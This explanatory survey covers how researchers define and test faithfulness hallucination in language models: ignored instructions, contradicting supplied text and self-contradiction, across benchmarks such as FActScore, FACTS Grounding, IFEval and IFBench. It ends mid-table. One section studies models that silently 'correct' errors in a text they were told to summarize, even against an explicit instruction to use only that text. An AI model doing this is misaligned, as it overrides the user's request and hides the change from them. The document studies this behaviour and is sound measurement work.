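# Measuring faithfulness hallucination in language models: tests for ignored instructions and self-contradiction

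## What faithfulness hallucination is and what a test of it needs

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers call some of its errors hallucinations, meaning output that is fluent and plausible but wrong by some standard. A factuality hallucination is output that facts about the world contradict or cannot support, such as an invented court case. A faithfulness hallucination is output that conflicts with the user's instructions, with a text supplied in the prompt or with the model's own words, whether or not the output is true. Checking the facts will often miss this second kind, because every statement in the output can be true.

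Suppose a user writes, "In one sentence, name the capital of Australia and say whether it lies on the coast." Here are four possible answers.

| Answer | True of the world? | Does the task as requested? | Agrees with itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is Canberra, which lies inland. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney, which lies on the coast. | No | Yes, in form | Yes |
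| Canberra is the capital of Australia. Parliament moved there in 1927. | Yes | No | Yes |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra, an inland city on the Pacific coast. | No | Yes, in form | No |

A reader can find the error in the Sydney answer by checking an atlas. Every statement in the answer about Parliament is true, so a reader has to compare the answer with the request to see that it uses two sentences instead of one and leaves out the coast. The answer with the "inland city on the Pacific coast" contains a falsehood, as any contradiction about the world must, but a reader who has never heard of Canberra can reject it from the wording alone.

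If the prompt also included a page from a 1920 almanac that gives Melbourne as the capital, and an instruction to answer from that page only, the first answer in the table would fail, although it was perfect under the original prompt.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give a similar case in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. A model is told that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is then asked where he lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher in general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues conclude that an output can be judged only after the tester has fixed a reference world W (what makes claims true or false), a view (the part of W available to the model) and a conflict policy P (which source takes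 precedence when two disagree). The output is then a hallucination if it contains at least one claim c for which T(c), the truth value of c under W and P, is "false". T(c) can also be "unknown", but that alone does not make the output a hallucination.

### How the taxonomies divide the failures

The word "hallucination" was once used more narrowly in machine translation and summarization, where there was always a source text. Researchers called a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicted the source and extrinsic if nobody could verify it from the source. Chatbots often have no source text, so *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposed separating factuality hallucination from faithfulness hallucination, and divided the second into three subtypes.

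Instruction inconsistency is output that does a different task from the one requested or breaks a stated requirement. In the survey's example, a user asks the model to translate the English question "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, and the model instead answers it correctly, saying that the capital is Paris. Huang and colleagues limit this subtype to unintentional departures from harmless requests, which excludes refusals on safety grounds. A tester cannot observe intention, so in practice they have to decide beforehand which refusals are legitimate.

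Context inconsistency is output that contradicts a text supplied in the prompt or is not supported by it. An example is a summary that places the source of the Nile in the mountain ranges of central Africa when the supplied passage places it in the Great Lakes region.

Logical inconsistency is contradiction inside the output, often between steps of reasoning. For example, a model solving 2x + 3 = 11 correctly reaches 2x = 8 but then concludes that x = 3. (This example follows the survey's table. Its running text gives the faulty result as x = 4, which is the right answer.) Self-contradiction is a broader term. It means that the same model makes two statements, in one answer or in separate answers, that cannot both be true under the same conditions, and withdraws neither. A model that writes "x = 3" and then corrects itself does not meet this definition.

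*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adopts this scheme and subdivides it into 11 types, seven of them under faithfulness. It splits instruction inconsistency in two. In a task type inconsistency, the model does the wrong task, such as removing duplicates from a list of numbers when asked to add them up. In a task requirement inconsistency, the model does the right task but breaks a condition on format, length, subject or tone. The difference matters to users because they can often trim an overlong summary but can do little with an answer to a different question.

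Xu and colleagues also divide internal inconsistency into two kinds. One is contradiction within the output, as when a recipe for a White Grapefruit Mule ends by wishing the reader a pleasant Red Grapefruit Mule. The other is structural incoherence, which includes plain repetition, such as a list of ingredients with the same quarter cup of milk twice. A test for self-contradiction should leave out such repetition because it contradicts nothing.

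The finer types differ in how easy they are to detect. Xu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter detector and scored it by F1, a figure out of 100 that falls both when a detector misses cases and when it raises false alarms. The detector scored 90 on structural incoherence, 74 on contradiction within the output, 63 on task type and only 47 on task requirements. A single "faithfulness" score would have hidden this large gap. GPT-4o had inserted a single error into each sound output, and human annotators checked the result. Errors that models make unprompted may be harder or easier to find.

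In *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) classify hallucinations differently, treating logical inconsistency as a separate category alongside factual and faithfulness hallucination. They define faithfulness in terms of instructions. A query q contains a set of instructions I(q), and a response is unfaithful if it does not satisfy every instruction in the set. In their example, a user asks for the date Joe Biden took office and the opponent he defeated. The reply "January 20, 2021" satisfies only the first requirement, so it counts as a faithfulness hallucination, though a milder one than a reply that satisfies neither. A response is logically inconsistent if it contains two propositions that contradict each other, even if the rest is true and follows the instructions.

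Li and colleagues concede that the three kinds of failure can overlap. One of their sample responses, to a request for Biden's achievements as president, gives 2020 as the year he took office and credits him with tariffs from Donald Trump's term. They find all three failures in it: a wrong date, a contradiction about whose record the response describes, and no achievements. A test that allows one label per answer would record only one of these failures.

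### Whether disobedience is hallucination at all

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define hallucination more narrowly, as output inconsistent with the model's training data (extrinsic) or with the input context (intrinsic). They object that the scheme of Huang and colleagues confuses hallucination with factual error and has no place for consistency with training data. If a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Games, the answer is wrong after Paris 2024, but they do not count it as hallucination because it matches the training data. If a model reads a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and answers "Paris" when asked what the document says, they count the answer as hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though Paris did host the Games.

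This definition is useful because nobody has to settle disputed facts to apply it. But outsiders can rarely inspect training data, so Bang and colleagues have to use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models trained on it. They also say little about self-contradiction. The paper's opening sentence lists conflict with a model's own previous outputs among the things people call hallucination, but the taxonomy has no category for it. All three of the intrinsic tests they recommend compare output with a supplied text.

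Liu and colleagues do not count ignored instructions as hallucination. They define a hallucination as a false picture of the world that shows in the output. If a model's picture of the world is correct but it ignores its goal, they call that an instruction-following error. This distinction has considerable merit, since a model that writes 60 words under a 50-word limit has not misdescribed anything. But if the model introduces that text as "a 50-word summary", it has made a false claim about its own output, which their definition seems to cover.

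By contrast, *HalluClear* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, lists disregard of an explicit step such as "click the back button" as a type of hallucination, and *HalluScan* (2026) makes "instruction hallucination" a third main category alongside factual and faithfulness errors. The following table applies four of the definitions to the same outputs.

| Output | Huang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
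|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer that breaks a length limit | Faithfulness hallucination | Unclear; none of their tests covers it | Faithfulness hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| Two conflicting statements in one answer | Faithfulness hallucination | No category of its own | Logical inconsistency | Hallucination if either is false in W |
| Outdated fact that matches the training data | Factuality hallucination | Not a hallucination | Factual hallucination | Hallucination if W is today's world |
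| True answer that contradicts a supplied page | Faithfulness hallucination | Intrinsic hallucination | Faithfulness hallucination if the user required the page | Hallucination if P puts the page first |

The choice of definition changes what a published number means. A model that keeps exceeding word limits has a high hallucination rate under Huang and colleagues' scheme but may have a rate of zero under Liu and colleagues' scheme. Under Bang and colleagues' definition, a developer can lower the rate by training a model to decline to answer when its confidence is low, a remedy Bang and colleagues mention. That doesn't help a user whose model gives the right answer in the wrong form. A faithfulness score as Li and colleagues define it doesn't cover self-contradiction.

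The label also affects where the evidence can be found. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, reports that in its instruction-following tasks, 30.6% of failed attempts passed every check on the final state and the final response but broke an instruction. Those tasks add instructions to problems that a reference model could already solve, so the figure is weak evidence of how common such failures are in ordinary use. But the benchmark does measure the failure that Huang and colleagues call instruction inconsistency, and a search for hallucination benchmarks would miss it.

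Researchers do not seem close to agreeing on a definition. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, the definition they favor. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, gives no pooled frequency of hallucination types because the underlying studies use incompatible definitions, prompts and domains. The scheme of Huang and colleagues has one practical advantage over its rivals for testing, which is that each faithfulness subtype is defined by what the tester must compare the output with.

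### The parts of a test

A test of faithfulness hallucination needs an item, which is the prompt or conversation the model receives, and a reference, which is whatever the output has to agree with. It also needs a way to elicit the failure, because a request that every model handles well produces no failures to measure. A judge (a person, a program or another model) then decides whether each output passes, and a score summarizes the verdicts as a number.

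Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, offer a compact example. Their items include multiple-choice questions, each of which they gave to a model twice: once with the normal instruction to pick the correct option, and once with an instruction to pick an incorrect one. The reference in the second case is the reversed instruction. The elicitation comes from habit, because training has rewarded models for correct answers. The judge is a program that compares the chosen letter with the answer key. For the score they define an instruction-following failure rate:

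failure rate = (items answered correctly under both instructions) ÷ (items answered correctly under the normal instruction)

The denominator excludes questions the model could not answer, so a wrong answer given out of ignorance does not count as following the instruction. On a set of school reading-comprehension questions, the smallest model tested, with 0.8 billion parameters, had a failure rate of about 96%, meaning it almost always gave the right answer when told not to. A model of the same family with 27 billion parameters had a failure rate of about 4%.

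The score misses some failures, though. In the arithmetic version, the reversed instruction is to return twice the correct answer, but the failure rate counts only replies that repeat the original number. A reply of three times the correct answer would not be counted.

Self-contradiction needs a different kind of test because the model produces the reference during the test, so nobody can write an answer key in advance. The judge has to compare two of the model's statements and decide whether they contradict each other.

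### Entailment, contradiction and judge models

Linguists and computer scientists use three standard terms for that relation. One sentence entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second, contradicts it if they cannot both be true, and is neutral toward it if neither relation holds. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presents about 570,000 sentence pairs with these labels, collected by showing workers photo captions. If a caption describes two dogs running through a field, "There are animals outdoors" must be true, a sentence about puppies chasing a stick might be true, and one about pets sitting on a couch must be false.

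The labels depend on an assumption about what the sentences describe. If one sentence reports a boat sinking in the Pacific and another reports a boat sinking in the Atlantic, they contradict each other if they describe the same event and are neutral if they describe two. Bowman and colleagues point out that applying either assumption everywhere causes problems. Almost nothing but universal claims can conflict if annotators never assume a shared event. If they always assume one, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradicts a sentence about somebody's lunch. Tying both sentences to one photographed scene solved most of this problem, yet all five annotators agreed on only 58% of the pairs that the team rechecked. This ambiguity is why the definition of self-contradiction includes the phrase "under the same conditions". A model that gives a shop's opening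 time as nine and later as ten has contradicted itself only if both answers refer to the same shop on the same kind of day.

Logical impossibility is also too strict a standard for contradiction in ordinary prose. De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008), in *Finding Contradictions in Text*, proposed instead that two texts contradict each other if they are extremely unlikely to both be true.

A neutral claim, which the reference text neither supports nor contradicts, fails a test against a supplied document because the definition of context inconsistency includes unsupported claims. In a test for self-contradiction, a neutral claim passes because it only adds new information to what the model said earlier. A tester who reuses a document checker to look for self-contradiction will flag every new statement unless they change the checker to accept neutral claims.

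When a simple program can't make a judgment, testers now commonly use a judge model, a language model that receives the output, whatever the output must agree with and a criterion, and returns a verdict. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) turned Huang and colleagues' five types of hallucination into yes-or-no tasks and compared judges on 9,852 items. They tested a general model, gpt-6-sol, and five "decision models", which choose among fixed verdicts, write no explanation and cost far less. They scored the judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad outputs caught and the share of good outputs passed, so guessing earns about 50%. On context inconsistency, the best decision model matched gpt-6-sol at about 83%. It scored 73% on logical inconsistency, compared with 77% for gpt-6-sol, and 71% on instruction inconsistency,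 compared with 79%. Each type came from different datasets, so the gaps may partly reflect the material.

The decision model and gpt-6-sol had the same balanced accuracy on context inconsistency, but they made very different errors. The decision model missed 31.5% of the inconsistent responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the consistent ones, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. Annotators had marked about 35% of the responses as inconsistent with their source. At these error rates, the decision model would flag about 26% of the responses and gpt-6-sol about 52%.

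## Why tests of factual accuracy miss ignored instructions and contradictions

Many of the best-known hallucination scores come from tests of factual accuracy. These tests compare a model's output, which can be anything from a single date to a full biography, with facts about the world. How many ignored instructions and contradictions they miss depends on what counts toward the score.

### Short answers and common misconceptions

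The simplest design tests one fact per question. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short questions that each have a single indisputable answer. They selected questions that were hard for GPT-4 and graded each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

The request does affect this score. If a question asks when someone was born and the model gives the true date of death, the response fails because it doesn't match the key. But the response only has to supply the fact, because the key doesn't cover length, format or tone. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes a recall test with 2,104 questions, each of which asks for exactly one fact by design. That makes grading easier, but it also means the test can't catch a model that answers only half of a question, as in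 the earlier Joe Biden example.

Later work on SimpleQA has improved its facts without changing its format. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found wrong labels, redundant questions and a bias toward certain topics in the original benchmark, and produced a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. A score on the cleaned set is better evidence of what a model knows, but not of whether it follows instructions.

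An answer of a few words also leaves little room for a contradiction, which may appear only when the same model writes at greater length. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) compares 16 models' answers to the same factual questions asked alone and as part of a longer request. It used 600 queries and found systematic mismatches. For example, a model can answer "When was Einstein born?" correctly and then fail to give the same date when writing about his life. If it gives a different date, it has contradicted itself, but a tester who asks only the short question records a pass.

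*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measures whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. It has 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for humans. Judged on truth alone, a true response that dodges the question or is in the wrong format is not an error.

Bang and colleagues complain that people often mistake TruthfulQA for a hallucination benchmark. They also report that its questions have entered training data and that some of its reference answers are wrong. A high score today is therefore weak evidence even that a model avoids common misconceptions.

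### Claim precision

A long answer can mix true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer loses information. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, dealt with this by splitting each output into atomic claims and checking every claim against a trusted source. They asked models for biographies and used Wikipedia as the source. For an output y, let A(y) be its list of atomic claims and C the source. The score for that output is its claim precision:

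claim precision of y = (number of claims in A(y) that C supports) ÷ (number of claims in A(y))

A model's FActScore is the average of this figure over all the prompts it responds to.

The fraction doesn't take the user's request into account. If a user asks how Mary I of England came to the throne, and the model writes ten claims about her childhood that the source supports, the answer scores 100%. Min and colleagues give a similar example, a short biography of Mary I that has high precision but leaves out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They say that the score covers only precision, and that relevance and consistency are outside the paper's scope.

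The human version of the test is a partial exception because annotators could label a claim "Irrelevant" if it clearly had nothing to do with the prompt. Such claims stayed in the denominator and lowered the score. They made up 8.3% of the labels for ChatGPT and 14.8% for PerplexityAI, which often copied unrelated search results. But human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic estimator. It receives a claim with retrieved passages and returns only "True" or "False", with no "Irrelevant" label. Even in the human version, that label identified irrelevant claims, but not missing answers or broken length limits.

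The average also leaves out refusals, so the 14.2% of biographies that ChatGPT declined to write did not count against it. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the refusal rate and the average number of claims beside the score.

The formula also omits pairs of claims. For an output with 60 claims, the test makes 60 checks against the source but compares none of the 1,770 possible pairs (60 × 59 ÷ 2).

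A contradiction still lowers the factual accuracy score, but only slightly. A reliable source cannot support both "she was born in 1516" and "she was born in 1518", so at least one of the two claims counts as unsupported. GPT-4's biographies contained 60.8 claims on average, and in a text of 60 claims, one unsupported claim lowers the score by 1.7 points. An otherwise perfect biography of that length that contradicts itself once scores 98.3%, the same as one with a single wrong date and no contradiction.

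More generally, if n claims include m separate contradictory pairs, precision can still be as high as (n − m) ÷ n. A text of 30 true statements, each followed by its denial, would score 50%, which is higher than the 42.5% scored by the biographies that InstructGPT wrote for Min and colleagues.

The argument that one side of a contradiction must fail also assumes that the source agrees with itself. Min and colleagues state this assumption, along with two others: that whether a source supports a claim is not debatable, and that all claims matter equally. They found an exception to the first in Wikipedia, where a table listed one award for a film-maker's work on *Kick* but a passage of text mentioned various awards. If a model repeated both versions, a test could count each as supported.

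Much of what people ask models to write has no source to check it against. A short story may make the narrator's sister older in one scene and younger in another. An itinerary may have the user check in to a Lisbon hotel on Monday and land in Lisbon on Tuesday. Wikipedia supports none of these claims, so a tester who applied claim precision would mark all such claims as unsupported, whether or not they are consistent, and would learn nothing about the contradictions. The same applies to opinions and to details that only the user knows. Min and colleagues accept that their method does not apply to open-ended or debatable material.

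### Cases where factual scoring rewards the failure

So far the tests have merely missed failures. Some scoring rules go further and give the disobedient output the higher mark.

A scoring rule for factual accuracy can penalize a model for following a length limit. Because a model can raise its precision by writing less, Bang and colleagues also measure recall in their long-answer test, dividing the number of supported claims by 32, and combine the two into an F1 score. The target of 32 claims is reasonable in that test because its prompts call for at least a paragraph. But if a user asked for two sentences, an entirely true answer of that length would contain only about nine claims, based on the roughly 4.4 claims per sentence that Min and colleagues counted in ChatGPT's writing. Its recall would be about 28% and its F1 about 44%. A model that ignored the limit and wrote eight equally true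 sentences would score about 100% on both.

The conflict is sharper when the supplied text contains an error. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that silently correct such errors. In its example, a student's work calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period, and a user asks for a summary of it. The model's summary calls him a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. That is true, but a teacher reading the summary would not learn of the student's mistake.

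To measure this, they took 1,000 Wikipedia texts and replaced the names of people, places and other entities with false ones. A "soft" method added random noise to the numerical representation of a name and picked the nearest word in a model's vocabulary, which might turn "Einstein" into "Bohr". A "hard" method used a language model to choose a plausible substitute of the same type. The tested models then summarized or rephrased the altered texts or answered questions about them. For the summaries and rephrasings, a program searched each output for the original name and the false one. If it found only the original, it counted the case as harmful factuality.

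With soft replacements, GPT-4o's summaries restored the original name for 5.35% of the altered entities, kept the false one for 10.66%, included both for 0.65% and included neither for 83.34%. The 5.35% rate is low mainly because a summary leaves most names out. Among the altered entities that GPT-4o mentioned, it gave only the original name about a third of the time. For entities central to the text, the overall restoration rate was 20.51%. Hard replacements led to far fewer corrections (2.11% for GPT-4o), so the result depends heavily on how the experimenters inserted the errors.

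Larger models generally restored more names than smaller ones from the same family. GPT-4o's rate was almost twice that of GPT-4o-mini, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's was about two and a half times that of a 1-billion-parameter one. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' greater knowledge of the world. If so, the same knowledge that raises a model's score on a factuality test would also cause it to restore names. The pattern was not uniform, since o4-mini had the highest rate of any model on soft replacements, at 7.65%.

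These corrections may not all be unfaithful, since the prompt was only "Summarize the given text" and some users would want errors corrected, preferably with the change pointed out. Adding an instruction to use only the given text removes most of that ambiguity. It cut the rate of corrections roughly in half, so many persisted despite the explicit instruction. A checker that used Wikipedia would count each of those restored names as supported and each faithfully reported error as unsupported.

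The correct answers in FaithEval, a 2024 benchmark, sometimes conflict with the facts. *aiXamine* (2025) describes the benchmark as 4,992 question-context pairs of three types. In the unanswerable type, the context lacks the needed detail and the model should reply "unknown". In the inconsistent type, documents disagree and the model should report the disagreement. In the counterfactual type, the context contradicts common sense or established fact, and the model passes only if it follows the context. If the counterfactual items were graded for factual accuracy, the verdicts would reverse and a perfectly faithful model would score zero on them.

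*Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of models, uses FaithEval's 2,400 unanswerable and 1,500 inconsistent items but leaves out the 1,092 whose correct response is false. The remaining items can still separate truth from faithfulness. In one, the context gives data on solo drivers for 2009 but on carpoolers only for 2015, and the question asks which group was larger in 2009. A model that names the larger group fails even if it is right, because the context has no 2009 data on carpoolers.

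*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) proposes a test that isolates this kind of answer. Each question comes with two contexts that ideally differ only in whether they contain the key information. The model should answer when the information is present and abstain when it is missing. The tester also records the true answer to identify correct answers given without the evidence, which may mean that the model relied on memory. The table compares the two kinds of verdict.

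| Supplied text | Model's answer | Factual key | Faithfulness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the true answer | The true answer | Pass | Pass |
| Lacks the answer | The true answer, from memory | Pass | Fail |
| States a false answer | The true answer, from memory | Pass | Fail |
| States a false answer | The false answer in the text | Fail | Pass |
| Two documents disagree | The true version, with no mention of the conflict | Pass | Fail |

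How heavily a test should penalize a true addition is partly a matter of judgment. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had experts label 660 summaries by ten models and created a "benign" category for additions that the passage does not support but that a reader would accept or welcome. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fifth of the ten when only unwanted and questionable hallucinations counted, but tied for seventh when benign ones counted too. The benchmark concentrates on summaries on which automatic detectors had disagreed, so its rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

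### A conversation can still be a test of facts

Contradictions and forgotten instructions often build up over several turns, but whether a multi-turn benchmark detects them depends on what it scores, as HalluHard shows. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built *HALLUHARD* as a harder factuality test because models with web search were close to the maximum score on existing ones. GPT-5 in its thinking mode, for example, reached 95.1% on SimpleQA, where about 3% of the reference answers are thought to be wrong.

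They wrote 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming. After each of the model's first two responses, another language model, playing the user, asks a follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns. Every question carries an instruction to support factual claims with citations. Outside programming, a judge model then extracts claims, samples five from each response and searches the web to see whether the cited work exists and supports the claim. The score is

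hallucination rate = (hallucinated claims) ÷ (claims extracted and verifiable)

This is one minus claim precision, with a web search as the source. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was about 60% without web search and about 30% with it, so the benchmark is hard. But the judge checks each claim separately, so the procedure would not detect a contradiction if the model recommended a drug in its first response and warned against it in the third. The sample would rarely contain both statements anyway. The responses that Fan and colleagues annotated by hand had about 12 claims each, and at that length a random sample of five claims from each response would include both halves of a given contradiction about 17% of the time.

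The score also doesn't directly measure whether the model followed the instruction to cite. The extractor accepts only claims that come with a reference, so uncited sentences would be left out of the calculation. In programming, the judge reads the whole response but looks only for invented packages, imports and functions, so working code that does something other than what was requested would pass.

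Fan and colleagues found that hallucination rates rose in later turns on the tasks that require citations, partly because models repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first response appeared again later. A model that repeats a false reference is consistent with itself, so the repeated reference would fail a factuality test but pass a test for self-contradiction. Fan and colleagues deliberately left out faithfulness to supplied text, arguing that it is too entangled with the ability to follow instructions to be a clean measure of hallucination. That choice is defensible for their purpose, but it means that a low hallucination rate on HalluHard does not show that a model follows instructions.

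### How many benchmarks cover instruction errors

*PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough count of how many benchmarks cover instruction errors. It compares eight earlier benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, FActScore and Bang and colleagues' HalluLens, by whether each covers wrong knowledge, missing knowledge, reasoning errors and instruction errors. Only FollowBench, a test of instruction following, is marked as covering instruction errors, and it is not marked as covering either kind of knowledge error.

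This audit comes from the paper that introduces the new benchmark, which the same table presents as the only one to cover all four areas. The eight benchmarks were selected for the paper, and a different selection could have given a different count. The table has no column for self-contradiction, so it can't show how many of the benchmarks test for it.

PRISM's results are more useful for judging whether factual scores predict how well models follow instructions. Wu and colleagues tested 24 models on 9,448 items and correlated the models' rankings across the four areas. The ranking on knowledge errors agreed least with the ranking on instruction errors. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of knowledge errors, 13.80%, but ranked 11th on instruction errors, at 15.77%. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 21st on knowledge errors and fourth on instruction errors.

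The rankings exaggerate some of these differences. Only about two percentage points separate fourth place from 11th on instruction errors, and the items in each area differ in difficulty. Still, knowledge scores would have been a poor guide to which of these models follow instructions.

### Factuality tests that also check the request

Some factuality tests do check whether the output answers the user. The clearest example is FACTS Grounding, a test of 1,719 prompts introduced in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments), a user request and a system instruction that tells the model to rely on the document. A response counts as accurate only if the document or the rest of the prompt supports every claim that needs support.

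Jacovi and colleagues saw that a model could do well on a test of factual accuracy by saying almost nothing. In one of their examples, the request is to summarize the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a research report, and the response is that wind energy is renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too". This response is useless, even though nothing in it conflicts with the report.

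They therefore added an eligibility step. Three judge models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each receive the request, the response and a baseline response for comparison. Each judge lists the instructions in the request, ranks them by importance, checks the response against each one and reports no issues, minor issues or major issues. If all three judges report major issues, the response is ineligible and counts as inaccurate, no matter how well the document supports it.

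This does check whether a response addresses the request, so ten true claims about Mary's childhood would no longer score 100%. Jacovi and colleagues report that it reduced final scores by only 1% to 5%. On their published averages, the nine models lost 0.4 to 2.9 points, and the top two changed places.

The effect is small partly because the step misses most of the bad responses. Jacovi and colleagues tested the judges on 450 responses with known labels. They don't specify which label counts as positive in the published error rates, but the figures make sense only if it is "ineligible", which would apply to a third of the set. On that reading, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 63% of the ineligible responses, Gemini 1.5 Pro 74% and GPT-4o 81%. Since a response is disqualified only when all three judges agree, the panel can't catch more than GPT-4o does alone, so it would catch at most 19% of the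 ineligible responses, or 29 out of 150. Jacovi and colleagues chose the unanimity rule to remove only the worst responses and keep the benchmark focused on grounding.

The judges also receive only the request, not the document the model was given. Jacovi and colleagues tested the judges with and without the document, and all three worked better without it. A judge that lacks the document can identify a vague summary of wind energy, but it can't detect that a specific summary omits the main disadvantage given in the report.

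The system instruction also seems to be missing from what the judge receives. In one published item, the system instruction requires headed sections with exactly three bullet points each, while the user request is only "which famous economists are mentioned?" A judge that received just the question could not detect an answer in the wrong format. Even if the user request had included this requirement, a judge that considered the breach a minor issue would still pass the response.

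This test handles contradictions somewhat better than claim precision does. One unsupported claim fails the whole response, so a response with two conflicting statements about the document's contents fails instead of losing 1.7 points, provided that the grounding judges detect the problem. The verdict still doesn't identify the problem as a contradiction. Conflicting statements that need no support from the document, such as two opposite recommendations offered as opinion, can both pass.

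The updated suite from Cheng and colleagues keeps the eligibility step, with new judges, but its image test handles incomplete answers differently. Human annotators list facts for each question and mark some as essential. A response counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and does not contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. GPT-5 mini had the highest share of responses without a contradiction (65.1%) but ranked fifth on accuracy (41.5%) because many of its responses left out essential facts.

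In the version Cheng and colleagues validated, the judge requires a response to cover only half the essential facts, so a response can omit a substantial part of the answer and still pass. The judge counts a contradiction when the response conflicts with the reference material, not when two statements in the response conflict with each other. The list of essential facts covers only the image, so a request to describe a mural in two sentences without naming the artist would need two further checks, one for the length and one for the name.

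## Checking instructions with computer programs

A short program can make both checks by counting the sentences in the description of the mural and searching them for the artist's name. A constraint is one separately checkable requirement in a request, and testers call it verifiable if a program can decide whether an output satisfies it. Programs are cheap to run and always return the same result for the same output. But a program checks only what somebody has written code for, and users usually want more than that.

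### Templates, parameters and functions

The best-known benchmark of this kind is IFEval. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with 25 types of constraint. Each type has a sentence template with gaps for parameters, such as "Finish your response with this exact phrase {end_phrase}." A function then takes the response and the parameters and returns pass or fail.

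Suppose a user writes, "Email Sam that Friday's party starts at four. Use at most 30 words and finish with this exact phrase: P.S. I do like the cake". (The closing phrase is an example from Zhou and colleagues.) One function splits the response at the spaces and returns a pass if there are 30 pieces or fewer. The other returns a pass if the response ends with exactly the characters in the phrase.

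| Response | At most 30 words | Exact ending | Does it do what the user wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Hi Sam, Friday's party starts at four. P.S. I do like the cake` | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| `P.S. I do like the cake` | Pass | Pass | No, it doesn't mention the party |
| `Hi Sam, Friday's party starts at four. P.S. **I do like the cake**` | Pass | Fail | Yes |

The last response fails only because the model put asterisks around five words to make them bold. Zhou and colleagues added a lenient check for such cases. It deletes asterisks, the first line or the last line, in every combination, and passes the response if any resulting version passes. This can also pass responses that break the instruction, since a response that is over the word limit may fall under it once the program deletes the first line. Zhou and colleagues therefore report results from both the original check, which they call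 "strict", and the lenient one, which they call "loose". "Strict" means only that the program checks the text as the model wrote it; whether to give partial credit is a separate choice.

Neither check catches the response that leaves out the party, because no function tests whether the response tells Sam the time. Zhou and colleagues also excluded requirements such as a funny tone, which a person or a judge model would have to assess.

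The researchers built the 541 prompts by attaching one to three random constraints to simple tasks. They then used a language model to remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, and edited every prompt by hand. In November 2023, GPT-4 satisfied all the constraints in 76.9% of the prompts on the strict check and 79.3% on the loose one.

### New constraints for models that had practised the old ones

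By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had learned IFEval's 25 constraint types rather than the general skill of following instructions. Developers could generate any amount of training data from the published list of constraints, and the technical report on the model Nemotron-4 340B describes this practice.

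Pyatkin and colleagues responded with IFBench, which has 58 new constraint types and 300 prompts. Most prompts add a constraint to a real user's chatbot request, which the researchers had kept out of public datasets. One constraint requires two statements for every question, and another allows only words whose length is a prime number. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on IFBench. TÜLU-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench.

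That gap doesn't prove overfitting, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose hard constraints. A model trained on neither list would probably also do worse at using words of prime length than at avoiding commas. A smaller experiment in the same paper is better evidence. They trained models on IFEval's own templates but with different numbers, for example limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. These models consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the same range of numbers as the test. Part of an IFEval score can therefore come from familiarity with particular numbers, even when the template is the same.

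The IFBench paper also tested whether training on more types of constraint helps a model follow new ones. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The pass-or-fail functions supplied the reward. The training constraints were IFEval's 25 types plus 29 others, none of which appear in IFBench.

| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
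|---|---|---|---|---|
| TÜLU-3-8B, earlier checkpoint | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
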